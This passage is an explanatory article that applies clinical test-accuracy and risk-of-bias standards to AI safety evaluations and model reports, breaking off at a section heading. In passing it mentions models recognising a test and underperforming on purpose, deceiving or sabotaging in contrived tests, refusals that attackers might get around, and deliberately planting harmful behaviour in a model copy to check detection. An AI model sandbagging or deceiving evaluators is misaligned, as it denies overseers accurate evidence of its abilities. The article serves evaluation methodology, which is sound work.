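# Clinical reporting and risk-of-bias standards applied to AI safety evaluations

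## The clinical standards and the evaluations they would judge

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully or has adequate safeguards. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, run these evaluations before release and publish many of the results. Government institutes and other outside testers also publish theirs. The results look like measurements, such as the percentage of harmful requests refused, a score on a virology quiz or a rate of deception. Their reliability depends on how the evaluators chose the questions, scored the answers and handled failed runs, which readers can check only if the evaluators reported these details.

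Medicine has long had to deal with careless studies that can make a poor test look good, and with thin reports that can hide the carelessness. Medical researchers have responded with two kinds of instruments. Reporting guidelines list what a study report must state, and risk-of-bias tools give readers a structured way to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its result. Both kinds now have versions for AI in health care. Because they were designed with patients in mind, most of the applications to AI safety that follow are extrapolations. The exception is STREAM, a reporting standard written for AI model reports.

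### A study of a medical test

Adults who feel pain when they urinate often get a dipstick test, in which a nurse dips a plastic strip into a urine sample and reads the result from the colour of its pads. To find out how well the strip detects infection, researchers might enrol 1,000 such adults at ordinary clinics, ask the nurses to read the strips, and send part of every sample to a laboratory that tries to grow bacteria from it. The adults are the participants. The dipstick is the index test, the test whose accuracy is under study, and infection is the target condition, which the test should detect. The laboratory culture is the reference standard, which *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present.

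The best available reference standard can still be imperfect. Culture is the usual reference standard for urinary infection, but Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) note in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* that the amount of growth that counts as positive may vary. Their text is a draft chapter of the handbook for reviewers at Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

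Once every participant has both results, the researchers can count how often the two agree. The counts make a two-by-two table, here with invented numbers:

| | Culture shows infection | Culture shows no infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipstick positive | 240 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 310 |
| Dipstick negative | 60 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

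Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive (240 of 300, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative (630 of 700, or 90%). A patient who has just tested positive needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are right (240 of 310, or 77%). The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right (630 of 690, or 91%). Prevalence is the share of all participants who have the condition, here 30%.

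Predictive values move with prevalence, even when the test itself stays the same:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, the same strip used on 1,000 people without symptoms, 30 of whom have an infection, turns positive for 24 of the infected people and 97 of the other 970. Only 24 of the 121 positive results are correct, so the positive predictive value drops from 77% to 20%.

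Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are constant. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. An accuracy figure therefore describes how a test performs in a particular group of people, and a report that doesn't describe the group omits part of the result.

### Random error, bias and applicability

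Random error is larger when a study has fewer participants. If the study had found only 30 infected adults and the strip had detected 24 of them, the estimated sensitivity would still be 80%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 90%. With 240 of 300 detected, the interval runs from about 75% to 84%.

A larger sample does not reduce bias, which is systematic error. Suppose a study of a test strip for an infection had recruited its uninfected group from healthy blood donors. Donors have few of the complaints that can cause a false positive, so the strip would look more specific than it is in a clinic. Recruiting 100,000 donors would only produce a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. As Reitsma and colleagues point out, a confidence interval does not show whether systematic error is present. The bias in a single study usually can't be measured, but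 a reader can examine the design, judge the risk of bias, and sometimes guess its direction.

Applicability is how well the question a study answered matches the question a reader has. A flawless study of a rapid antigen test in children may not show how the test performs in adults. Applicability also depends on where the test fits in a patient's care. Reitsma and colleagues give the example of a PET-CT scan for cancer, which doctors can use as the first examination after diagnosis or as an extra one after ordinary staging has found nothing. Accuracy may differ between those uses, so two readers can correctly reach opposite judgments about the applicability of the same unbiased study.

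The distinction is worth keeping strict for safety evaluations, because a badly run test needs a different remedy from a well-run test of something other than the model people are using.

### What a reporting guideline can and cannot settle

A reporting guideline sets out what researchers should disclose. Suppose the dipstick researchers write, "We compared hospital patients with confirmed infections against healthy staff, and chose the colour cut-off after looking at the results." STARD has items for how participants entered the study and whether cut-offs were pre-specified or exploratory, and the researchers have met it on those points. But a reviewer using a risk-of-bias tool would flag both choices as serious warnings.

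The reverse case, in which a report leaves out a design feature, is more common and more frustrating. Reitsma and colleagues observe that the reader then cannot tell a sound study with a poor write-up from an unsound one. The appropriate rating in that case is "unclear". Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) state in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that their guideline is not a quality appraisal tool and that readers who want to appraise quality should use another instrument.

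Reviewers often use reporting standards and risk-of-bias tools together. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a systematic review of 23 studies, checked reporting with TRIPOD-LLM and risk of bias with an adapted QUADAS-2. It found that studies often omitted details of the model's implementation and of the prompting, and seldom shared code. Without the prompts, nobody can repeat the test or judge whether a different prompt would have changed the answer.

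### The standards by type of study

**Test accuracy.** STARD 2015 is the reporting guideline for studies like the dipstick example. Its 30 items follow the order of a scientific paper and are meant to help readers judge bias and applicability. They include eligibility criteria, the handling of missing and indeterminate results, the two-by-two table and a diagram of how participants moved through the study. Bossuyt and colleagues added several items to the original 2003 list, including the intended sample size, the registration number, the location of the full protocol and the role of the funders.

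STARD-AI does the same for AI-based diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe 18 items that are new or modified from STARD 2015, which they agreed on with more than 240 international stakeholders. These items cover the datasets, the AI test and its evaluation, and algorithmic bias. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes who annotated the data and with what experience, how the developers built the test, any commercial interests, and whether outputs are stored and open to audit.

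**Prediction models.** A prediction model, such as the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, estimates the probability that a person has a condition or will develop it. TRIPOD+AI is the reporting guideline for studies that develop or evaluate such models, whether built with older statistical methods or machine learning. It has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems. Collins and colleagues say in its glossary that the data used to evaluate a model should not include any participant whose data were used to train or tune it.

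TRIPOD-LLM extends that guideline to large language models in biomedicine. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the design and the task. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a library of reporting guidelines, lists TRIPOD-LLM as covering studies that develop, tune, prompt-engineer or evaluate a language model. Of the clinical guidelines, it covers the technology closest to that described in a frontier model report.

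*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the risk-of-bias tool that goes with this group. It has 16 questions about the quality of a model's development and 18 about the risk of bias in its evaluation. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. One of the evaluation questions is about data leakage, which happens when development data gets into the test and makes the model look better than it is.

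**Interventions.** CONSORT-AI extends CONSORT, the general reporting guideline for randomised trials, with 14 items for trials of treatments that have an AI component. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, investigators should clearly describe the AI system, including the instructions and skills that users need, the setting, and the handling of inputs and outputs. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, lists human–AI interaction and the analysis of error cases as further concerns of CONSORT-AI.

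DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when a system that advises clinicians is first used live on a small scale. It emphasizes safety and human factors, such as whether clinicians follow or override the system's advice. The checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and 10 generic ones.

### The questions in QUADAS-2

QUADAS-2, from 2011, is a risk-of-bias tool for test-accuracy studies, and by 2022 it was the one reviewers used most. Reviewers answer signalling questions in each of its four domains, which are factual questions where a "no" indicates possible bias. They also rate applicability in three of the domains. The table paraphrases the version in Reitsma and colleagues.

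| Domain | Signalling questions | Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Participant selection | Did the study enrol a consecutive or random sample? Did it avoid a case-control design? Did it avoid inappropriate selection criteria? | Do the participants and setting match the reader's question? |
| Index test | Did readers of the test work without knowing the reference standard results? If there was a threshold, did the researchers fix it in advance? | Do the test and its use match the reader's question? |
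| Reference standard | Is it likely to classify the target condition correctly? Did its assessors work without knowing the index test results? | Is the condition it detects the one the reader means? |
| Flow and timing | Was the interval between index test and reference standard appropriate? Did all participants receive a reference standard? Did all receive the same one? Did the analysis include everyone? | Not rated |

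A case-control design recruits known positives and known negatives separately. Using the blood donors as negatives raised specificity. Sensitivity rises too, because researchers who look for confirmed cases tend to find typical or severe ones, which are easier to detect. Inappropriate selection has a similar effect, though less obviously. For example, a study of ultrasound for abdominal pain that excludes patients with a high body mass index leaves out the people who are hardest to diagnose with ultrasound.

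The threshold question addresses the bias that comes from choosing a cut-off after seeing the results. A dipstick's colour chart has several grades, and researchers could try each one as the cut-off and report whichever gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Some of that grade's advantage is due to chance, so it will probably do worse in new patients. The bias shrinks as studies grow, and Reitsma and colleagues regard it as a smaller problem in studies with at least 100 participants who have the condition and 100 who do not.

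Blinding matters more when reading a test takes more judgement. A nurse who has already seen the laboratory report may see colour on a doubtful test pad, whereas a machine reader will not. In the extreme case, the index test result is part of the evidence for the final diagnosis. Epidemiologists call this incorporation bias, and it inflates the test's measured accuracy because the test is partly compared with itself.

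Errors in the reference standard can push the estimate either way. If the culture and the strip are wrong on unrelated samples, the culture's mistakes count against the strip, which then looks less accurate than it is. If both are wrong on the same samples, the strip looks more accurate than it is, because their shared errors count as correct results. The study cannot show which has happened, because it treats the reference standard as correct. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments in which several pathologists read the same biopsies independently.

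Problems with flow and timing can badly distort a result even when the test and the patients stay the same. In the example of the 1,000 adults, suppose that, to save money, the laboratory cultures all 310 samples with a positive strip but only a random tenth of the 690 with a negative one. This is called partial verification. If the researchers then drop the uncultured samples, the table holds 240 true positives, 70 false positives, 6 false negatives and 63 true negatives. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 98% and specificity falls from 90% to 47%. If they instead count every uncultured sample as free of infection, sensitivity is again 98% and specificity is 91%, which makes a mediocre strip look excellent.

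Because the tenth was chosen at random, the researchers can recover the original table by multiplying its counts by ten. Reitsma and colleagues accept random verification if the analysis compensates for the sampling. There is no such simple correction when doctors decide which patients to verify.

The other flow-and-timing questions also concern errors in this table. If a patient takes antibiotics between the strip test and the culture, a true positive can look like a false positive. If positives are checked against a thorough reference standard and negatives against a lax one, the lax one will miss some infections, and the study will count them as true negatives. A study should also report how many patients were excluded and why, because the effect on the results depends on how many dropped out and whether their dropping out was related to the condition.

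Reviewers rate each domain as low, high or unclear risk. They can still rate a domain low after answering "no" to one of its questions if they give a specific reason. For example, a study that draws its positives and negatives at random from one consecutive series of patients gets a "no" on the case-control question but is still sound. "Unclear" is only for missing information. Reitsma and colleagues want at least two reviewers to agree on written rules for answering each question before they start, and then to work independently. They also allow reviewers to add questions for a particular topic, so long as "yes" always indicates low risk. Being able to add questions is useful to anyone who wants to apply the tool outside medicine.

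A companion tool, QUADAS-C (2021), covers studies that compare two tests. The best designs give every participant both tests or randomly assign each participant to one. Reviewers check whether the researchers gave either test an advantage, such as a more experienced reader or fresher samples, whether they judged both tests against the same reference standard, and whether data went missing at similar rates. Claims that a new AI model is safer than its predecessor are also comparisons, but they compare two models on the same test.

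### What QUADAS-3 changed

*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) revises the QUADAS tool. It was published on 17 February 2026, and the QUADAS team at the University of Bristol now recommends it as the current version. Its four domains are participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers rate applicability for the first three and finish with an overall judgement, which is now a formal part of the tool.

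The analysis domain has replaced the old flow-and-timing domain. Reviewers still work from a flow diagram of each study, as they did with QUADAS-2. Whiting and colleagues also changed some of the signalling questions, so the four from the old domain may not all appear word for word in the new one. "Flow and timing" is still a convenient name for what those four questions covered: who was tested, verified, excluded and analysed, and how long passed between the steps.

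Reviewers also now rate each estimate instead of the study as a whole. A dipstick study might report one sensitivity for a threshold fixed in advance and another for a threshold chosen afterwards, or one figure for all participants and another for those who came back for a second visit. The two figures in each pair deserve different ratings, so a single rating for the study would misjudge at least one of them.

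Reviewers also have to describe an ideal test accuracy trial before they open any study. In the University of Bristol's outline, they state the question and define the ideal trial once per review. For each study, they draw the flow diagram and choose which estimates to assess, then judge risk of bias, applicability and the overall result for each of those estimates. For the dipstick, the ideal trial might enrol every adult who comes to a general practice with painful urination over six months. A nurse reads each strip at a fixed cut-off without knowing the culture result, laboratory staff culture the same sample without knowing the strip result, and every participant appears in the table. Real studies will fall short of this ideal, but defining it commits reviewers to a standard before they know which studies it will count against.

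### Model reports and the evaluations inside them

A model report is the document a developer publishes with a model, usually called a "system card" or "model card". Reports range from a few pages to hundreds. A full one typically describes the model and its training briefly, gives scores on general benchmarks, and then presents the safety evaluations. These cover dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. They also cover how the model responds to harmful requests, whether it deceives or sabotages when it has the chance, and how strong its safeguards are. Many reports include findings from outside testers, and most end with the developer's own conclusion about how much risk the model poses.

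Developers use that conclusion to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links certain levels of dangerous ability to stronger safeguards, and evaluations are a large part of the evidence on whether a model has reached such a level. Governments, business customers and independent researchers read the report to form their own views. A false negative could put a dangerous ability into general use without the safeguards it calls for, while a false alarm costs the developer money and causes delay.

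A clinical reviewer would quickly notice two features of these documents. First, the developer often builds the model, designs the test, sets the threshold and writes the report. STARD includes an item on funding and the role of funders to expose this kind of situation. Second, one report may contain dozens of results from quite different kinds of test. A single rating for the whole document would mean very little, so the QUADAS-3 practice of judging each estimate suits model reports better than the older practice of judging each study. This conclusion is based on the structure of the reports and does not appear in any clinical source.

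The evaluations themselves fall into six broad designs:

| Design | What the evaluators do | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Put questions on hazardous subjects to the model and mark the answers against a key | Percentage correct |
| Judged responses | Send harmful requests and have people or another AI model (an AI judge) score the replies | Rate of refusal or of harmful compliance |
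| Behavioural tests | Place the model in a contrived situation where it could deceive, cheat or sabotage | Share of runs with the bad behaviour |
| Randomised trials | Assign people at random to do a task with or without AI help (an uplift trial) | Difference between the groups |
| Agent tasks | Let the model act through software tools over many steps, for example to break into a test network | Share of tasks completed |
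| Observation after release | Study real conversations, misuse cases and incidents | Counts or rates in actual use |

The clinical standards fit these designs unevenly. An uplift trial is a randomised trial of an intervention that includes AI, so CONSORT-AI applies almost unchanged. Observation after release partly resembles the early live studies that DECIDE-AI covers, but it happens on a much larger scale and without a clinician between the system and the person it affects. In the other four designs, evaluators test a model and report a score. Before reviewers can answer any QUADAS question about these designs, they have to decide whether the participant is the model, the prompt or the individual run, and the answer is not obvious. In many cases there is also no reference standard, such as a laboratory culture, to check the score against.

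## What counts as the patient, the test and the reference standard

Suppose a developer asks a new model 500 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and an AI judge grades the answers. In QUADAS terms, the participant could be the model, with the whole evaluation as the test. The participant could also be a single answer, with the AI judge as the test. The clinical guidelines contain neither mapping, so both are extrapolations. The choice between them affects the sample size and which faults a reviewer can find.

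In the model-level reading, each AI model is a participant. The index test is the entire evaluation, including its questions, prompts, tools, scoring and cut-off. The target condition is a dangerous ability, or harmful behaviour in actual use. A dangerous model that passes is a false negative. The reference standard would be the best available evidence of what the model enables people to do, such as a controlled experiment with human volunteers. The answer key shows whether the model answered a virology question correctly. It is not a reference standard in this sense because it doesn't show whether a model that answers correctly would help someone cause harm.

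In the response-level reading, each response is a participant, the AI judge is the index test, and labels from human experts are the reference standard. If experts label 100 responses as harmful and the judge flags 85 of them, its sensitivity is 85%. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, reports that the developers designed their AI judges to minimise the "false-safe rate", the share of violating responses that a judge passes as harmless (15% in the example above). They wanted it low because safety-trained models seldom produce violating responses, and a judge has to catch the few that occur. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can also use them to correct the reported rate of harm.

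At the model level, the index test is the score calculated from the judge's verdicts, so a judge that misses harmful responses makes the whole evaluation less sensitive. Even a perfect judge would not make the evaluation accurate if the prompts were unlike anything a real attacker would try.

In a clinical study of software that looks for tooth decay on X-rays, the participants are people and the software is the index test. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains that STARD-AI is for studies of this kind. In a safety evaluation, by contrast, the evaluators are examining the AI itself.

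| | Dipstick study | Clinical AI study | Model-level reading | Response-level reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Adult with symptoms | Dental patient | AI model | One response |
| Index test | Dipstick | AI that reads the X-ray | The whole evaluation | AI judge |
| Target condition | Infection | Tooth decay | Dangerous ability, or harmful behaviour in use | Harmful content |
| Reference standard | Laboratory culture | Dentists' examination | Often none; at best an experiment with people, or evidence from use | Expert labels |

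The difference affects which STARD-AI items a reviewer can carry over. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026), STARD-AI covers, among other things, the model's version, the conditions under which it ran, and how researchers turned its outputs into a decision. These items apply directly to the AI judge at the response level, but at the model level the version describes the participant, much as age and symptoms describe a patient.

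### Twenty models and forty thousand answers

The model-level reading usually provides little evidence. Suppose 20 models take the same evaluation, and a trustworthy reference standard shows that 5 of them have the dangerous ability.

| | Has the ability | Lacks the ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation flags the model | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Evaluation clears the model | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

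Sensitivity is 4 of 5, or 80%, the same as for the dipstick, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The data are compatible with an evaluation that detects nearly every dangerous model and with one that misses most of them. Specificity is 12 of 15, also 80%, with an interval from about 52% to 96%. Both intervals are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution because the usual approximation fails in small samples.

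Even if the evaluation had flagged all 5 dangerous models, the lower limit for sensitivity would be only 48%. To raise it above 90%, the evaluators would need to test 36 dangerous models and flag every one.

Now suppose each model answered 2,000 prompts, for 40,000 answers in all. Using many prompts makes the measurement of each model more precise. If a model gives harmful answers to 30% of such prompts, a sample of 2,000 will usually put the figure within about 2 percentage points. But the number of dangerous models in the table stays the same. Similarly, a nurse who dips 2,000 strips into one urine sample learns a lot about that sample but almost nothing about how the strip performs in other patients.

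Clinical reviewers call the same problem clustering. Kachmar and colleagues want reviewers of dental AI studies to record it, since several teeth can come from one patient. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* (Șușu, Botoncea and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 reports on a tissue stain that detects a cancer mutation. Some reports counted patients and others counted tumours or tissue samples, which was one reason the reviewers gave for not combining the results.

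Even the 20 models may not be 20 independent observations. Developers often build several models from one base model, and different companies train on overlapping data. If all 5 dangerous models were versions of the same base, an evaluation that worked on one would probably work on the others. Statisticians can approximate the effective sample size by dividing the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With four families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 20 models provide about as much information as 7 unrelated ones. The interval from 28% to 99% assumes independence, so it is probably too narrow.

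A typical model report covers one new model, perhaps with a few predecessors for comparison. If the model is treated as the patient, the report is closer to one patient's test result than to a study of the test's accuracy. A test result is useful only to a doctor who knows from other studies how often the test is wrong.

### Tests that clear a model for release

Doctors use some tests to confirm a disease and others to rule it out. Developers often use safety evaluations to rule out danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says many arguments for release assume that a model which doesn't show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. That assumption depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, which is how reliably it detects a capability when a model has it.

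The example of the 20 models shows why. Before testing, the odds that a model is dangerous are 5 to 15, or 1 to 3. A clear result multiplies the odds by the negative likelihood ratio:

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

The odds fall to 1 to 12, which matches the one dangerous model and 12 safe ones that the evaluation cleared. With the same specificity, they would fall only to about 1 to 5 if the sensitivity were 50%, and to 1 to 120 if it were 98%.

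Sensitivity is not sufficient, because an evaluation that flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity and be useless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt cuts those odds by only a third, and if the two rates are equal, a failed attempt provides no evidence. Kaur therefore objects to judging a procedure by its attack success rate, which leaves out how the procedure performs on safe models.

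Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a scale of danger. They define a test sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which the available tests detect danger at level y. They also assume that a test for a level above the model's true one always comes back negative. Their model thus has no false alarms, and the highest level detected is a lower bound on the true danger. If the true level is t and the threshold that matters is s, then

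chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrated from s to t

If r is constant at 2 per unit of danger, a model half a unit past the threshold goes undetected 37% of the time, and a model a full unit past it 14% of the time. Detection is least likely just after a model crosses the threshold, when a developer deciding on safeguards most needs it.

A false alarm is easier to tolerate if another test follows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a sequence that resembles medical triage. Developers may first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they can test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as guiding novices through laboratory work. The most resource-intensive step is to simulate a large part of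 an attack, with and without the model's help. The report adds that developers often run these assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them.

When developers stop at the first reassuring result, they create the same partial verification problem as in the dipstick study. Only flagged models get a more thorough test, so nobody finds out how many of the cleared ones were dangerous. Developers could then screen models for years, apparently successfully, and still have no estimate of the screening test's sensitivity.

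### An ideal trial for one safety claim

The University of Bristol introduced the ideal test accuracy trial to help reviewers judge applicability and focus their assessment of bias. Șușu and colleagues wrote one for their review of the tissue stain. It has the same main features as the dipstick trial and also requires that unclear results be handled openly.

A safety claim can be described in a similar way. Suppose a developer claims that a model gives novices no meaningful help with the laboratory work needed to produce a dangerous virus, and cites the model's low score on a virology question set as evidence. A reviewer would need to know how accurately that question set identifies models that do give such help. The illustrative trial below is arranged by the four QUADAS-3 domains.

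| Domain | Ideal trial |
|---|---|
| Participants | Every new frontier model that a group of developers prepares for release over several years, with one version from each base model. Nobody selects models because they look especially safe or dangerous. |
| Index test | The full question set, with a cut-off that the evaluators register in advance. Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort used to bring out what a model can do, is at least as strong as a determined attacker could manage. The evaluators do not know the reference standard results. |
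| Target condition | A rise of at least 10 percentage points in novices' success at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. For every model, including those that the question set clears, researchers randomly assign novices to work with the model or with the internet alone. Assessors know neither the novices' group nor the model's score. |
| Analysis | Both tests use the same checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Every model appears in the two-by-two table, the evaluators handle failed runs by a rule fixed in advance, and the confidence intervals allow for related models. |

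Nobody is likely to run this trial. It would need dozens of laboratory experiments with human volunteers, and there may never be enough dangerous models to estimate sensitivity well. The reference standard would also sometimes be wrong, since an experiment with 100 novices in each group would fail to detect a true rise in success from 10% to 20% about half the time.

A reviewer can compare a safety evaluation with an ideal one and raise concerns without knowing the evaluation's true sensitivity. If the developer tested one checkpoint and released another, the reviewer can ask whether the later training could have changed the ability. If the model refused many of the questions, the low score may reflect refusals that an attacker might get around, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the score risks bias, and using only theory questions to support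 a claim about practical skill makes applicability a concern.

### Where a model stops resembling a patient

A safety evaluation could in some respects be cleaner than any clinical study, because evaluators can copy a model exactly, while a hospital can't duplicate a patient. Evaluators can run the question set on one copy and a human experiment on another, with no delay between the two. They can also compare two evaluations on identical copies and, unless they give the model a memory, repeat a test without the first attempt affecting the second.

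Researchers can also create the condition, which would be unethical with patients. They can train a copy of a model to behave harmfully in certain situations, then test whether an evaluation detects the behaviour. This would supply known positives much faster than waiting for dangerous models to appear. However, it is a case-control design, and planted behaviour may be easier to detect than the same behaviour arising in ordinary training. The study could therefore overestimate the evaluation's sensitivity to harmful behaviour that was not planted.

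A more serious problem for the analogy is that an AI system can change after it is tested. A user can add tools, write new prompts or fine-tune an open model, and the developer can change the safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the related criticism that CONSORT and its companion for trial protocols assume a medical setting and an intervention that stays the same. Patients change too, and a negative test for infection does not stay valid for ever. But doctors know roughly how fast an infection develops, whereas a new tool can change what a model can do within a day.

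Models can also give different outputs for the same input, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. A model might give dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, so somebody has to decide what rate of harmful behaviour counts as having the condition. Doctors likewise diagnose high blood pressure by setting a threshold on a continuous scale, but they can base it on long records of strokes and heart attacks. No such record exists for catastrophic misuse, and evidence from models in use can supply part of one only after release.

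Kaur extends the objection, arguing that a measured harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling of prompts as well as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Medicine has a similar problem when patients conceal their drinking from a doctor, but not when a laboratory tests a urine sample for bacteria.

People might disagree about what condition an evaluation should detect. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the worry that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Evaluators might use a biology benchmark to test whether the model can write technically sound protocols. They might also test whether it helps a bad actor plan an attack, by measuring how much time it saves. A model could do well on the benchmark and save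 a planner hardly any time. The two tests would then give different results without either being wrong, because they detect different conditions.

### Medicine, measurement theory or engineering

Kaur argues for learning from medicine. Regulators once treated the absence of observed harm in small drug trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, they began to require trials that were registered in advance and large enough to support the claim. Medicine also has a theory of surrogate endpoints, which are convenient measurements that stand in for outcomes such as death. A surrogate supports a claim about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Much the same applies to a virology score that stands in for a model's help with a weapon. These lessons hold whether or not a model closely resembles a patient, because they concern what anyone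 can infer from a limited test.

An accuracy study assumes that a reference standard exists, but many safety concerns have none. Measurement theory addresses this problem, which Weidinger and colleagues illustrate with the history of the thermometer. Early thermometers gave different readings, and there was no correct one to check them against. Scientists improved the instruments and the concept of temperature together, partly by comparing several imperfect methods. Evaluators taking the same approach to deception or dangerous ability would first check whether different tests of the same supposed property agree, and only later estimate the tests' sensitivity.

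Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended using measurement theory and the methods of safety engineering. They found that 79% of the benchmarks reduced safety to pass-or-fail rates, which readers may mistake for probabilities of harm in use. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels in a principled way. They warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Clinical accuracy tools help little with severity because a two-by-two table counts a minor failure and a catastrophic one equally. Safety engineers consider how likely each failure is and how bad its consequences would be.

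Engineering assurance also suits decisions about a single product. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe. Bova and colleagues discuss proposals for AI developers to write them too. Someone deciding whether to release a model may care less about an evaluation's average accuracy across 20 other models than about why this one, with its safeguards, would not cause a disaster. A safety case can combine test scores with evidence about access controls, monitoring and the difficulty of an attack, but it still depends on the quality of each piece of evidence. Kaur describes how much weight to give a single result as a separate question, one level below the safety case.

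The disagreement is therefore partly about what evaluators should do first. At the response level, the clinical accuracy tools fit well where experts can label responses reliably, because those labels provide a usable reference standard. At the model level, sensitivity is meaningless until evaluators have defined the condition and shown that the test measures it. Some clinical questions apply even before then, such as whether the evaluators fixed the threshold in advance and included every run.

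A reviewer who borrows those questions should not present the result as a QUADAS rating. Kachmar and colleagues argue that QUADAS-3 does not apply to studies without an accuracy estimate, and that applying the older QUADAS-2 to them produces a judgement whose meaning is unclear. For dental studies with no established risk-of-bias tool, they recommend a descriptive appraisal, labelled as such. Most model-level safety scores have no accuracy estimate, so the same label would suit a review of them.

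## What medicine found about flawed studies and checklists

A reviewer who borrows questions from clinical checklists for a safety evaluation needs to know which ones matter most. In QUADAS-2, a healthy control group and an unblinded reader are each marked "no", but one may inflate a result far more than the other. Medical researchers have measured the effects of several such flaws. They have also studied, less thoroughly, whether reviewers agree on their ratings and whether the checklists improved research. Their figures all come from medicine, so applying them to AI models is an extrapolation.

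### How to measure the effect of a flaw

Meta-epidemiology is the study of how research methods affect research results. Researchers gather many studies of the same medical test, separate those with a particular flaw from those without it, and compare the test's reported accuracy in the two groups. They repeat this for other tests and average the differences. Because each comparison covers only one test, the result doesn't depend on whether careless researchers happened to study more accurate tests.

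A single comparison seldom shows whether a study's design biased its results. *A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease* found a pooled sensitivity of 96% in studies that used blood-bank samples and 88% in field studies. Specificity was 99% and 96%, respectively. Using blood donors makes a test look better in this way, but chance could easily have produced these differences (p = 0.24 for sensitivity and p = 0.44 for specificity).

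To average over tests as unlike as a questionnaire and a brain scan, researchers need one number for accuracy. They use the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) ÷ (false positives × false negatives)

For the 1,000 adults in the dipstick example, the diagnostic odds ratio is (240 × 630) ÷ (70 × 60), or 36. A test that does no better than guessing has a ratio of 1. The effect of a flaw is measured by the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the ratio in the flawed studies divided by the ratio in the sound ones. A value above 1 means the flaw makes tests look better.

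These relative ratios sound larger than the changes in sensitivity and specificity they represent. A flaw with a relative ratio of 3 would raise the dipstick's diagnostic odds ratio from 36 to 108. If the gain were split equally between the two on the odds scale, sensitivity would rise from 80% to about 87% and specificity from 90% to about 94%. That is still a serious distortion, because the published result would leave out more than a third of the missed infections.

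### Recruitment, reference standards and blinding

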